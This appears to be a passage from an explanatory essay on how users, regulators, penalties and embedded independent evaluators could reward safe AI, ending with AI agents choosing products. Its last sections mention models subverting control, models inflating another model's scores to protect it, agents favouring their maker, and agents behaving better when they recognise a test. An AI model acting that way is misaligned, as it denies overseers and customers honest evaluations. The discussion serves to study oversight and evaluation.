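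Penalties reduce the share of users who need to be checkers. A fine of 0.5 a round for unsafe developers lowers that share from 28 to 16 per cent, and a fine above 1 makes safety the better strategy even if every user is trusting. Bashir and colleagues find three stable outcomes in their fuller model. Users may reject AI while developers make it unsafe, widely adopt unsafe AI, or widely adopt safe AI. Wide adoption of safe AI requires penalties larger than the extra expense of safety, and checking that is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally.

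Users can save effort by checking less often after a developer has been safe for several rounds. Someone who checks the first three rounds and then one round in ten makes 3.7 checks on average over ten rounds. This works well in the model because a developer is either safe or unsafe throughout. A real company could behave well until its users checked less often, then cut corners on safety. Those users would have only about an even chance of catching it over the last seven rounds. The model also assumes that an unsafe product harms its user. A user whose chatbot harms somebody else has much less reason to check.

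Few people can inspect an AI system themselves, so *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), an earlier paper by Zainab Alalawi, Han and colleagues, models regulators as a third population that also copies successful strategies. Enforcing rules takes effort, so regulators may stop doing it. If users adopt AI only when its regulator has a good record, regulators have a reason to enforce the rules and developers have a reason to follow them. This works as long as enforcement doesn't take too much effort. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), a later study in which language models play the three roles, makes explicit the important assumption that users can see the regulator's reputation before they decide, which in practice requires someone to supply that information.

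### Evaluators inside companies

Independent evaluators could help users judge whether an AI is trustworthy. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI, access like that of its own employees. The company reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help rivals or criminals, but it can let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

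In its first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

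OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

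Critics told NPR that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

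The companies also choose their evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder for the same people to compare companies, and customers need such comparisons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to providing one, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, but it assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally, not how well their products serve customers.

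An evaluator's report affects the market only if its findings reach people who act on them. Suppose an evaluator finds 80 per cent of serious faults, the company's redactions leave 70 per cent of those findings in the published report, and 10 per cent of customers hear about each published finding. The chance that a customer learns of a given fault is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1, or less than 6 per cent. If ignoring the fault saves the company 1 per customer, and each customer who learns of it takes away business worth 10, the company loses money by ignoring it only when that chance is above 10 per cent. Reaching twice as many customers would raise the chance to about 11 per cent. Large business customers could account for much of that increase, because they have more at stake and can pay someone to read the reports.

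### Letting an AI choose

An AI agent could also do the checking. It could test several products, read every evaluation and remember what happened to thousands of other users. In the example with checkers, reducing the effort of checking from 0.36 to 0.036 would make checking worthwhile once 1 per cent of developers were unsafe, instead of 10 per cent. In Jiang and colleagues' first study, choosing the candidate who wrote the longer reply would have found the more profitable one in 76 per cent of rounds. Human selectors did so in 63 per cent of rounds, even in the second half of the game.

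That rule worked because none of the candidates knew about it. If shopping agents used it, developers would soon train their models to write longer replies, and length would no longer indicate trustworthiness. An agent's biases could also keep it from rewarding trustworthiness. The models that Laurito and colleagues tested preferred products described by an AI, and the models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* sometimes inflated another model's scores to protect it. An agent might also favour products made by the company that built it.

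A user who can't judge a chatbot is no better able to judge the agent that picks one. But the agent is easier for an outside evaluator to test. The evaluator can offer it products with known faults, swap the company names and see whether its recommendations depend on the faults or the names. The evaluator would have to disguise these tests as ordinary purchases, since an agent that recognised them might choose more carefully than usual.
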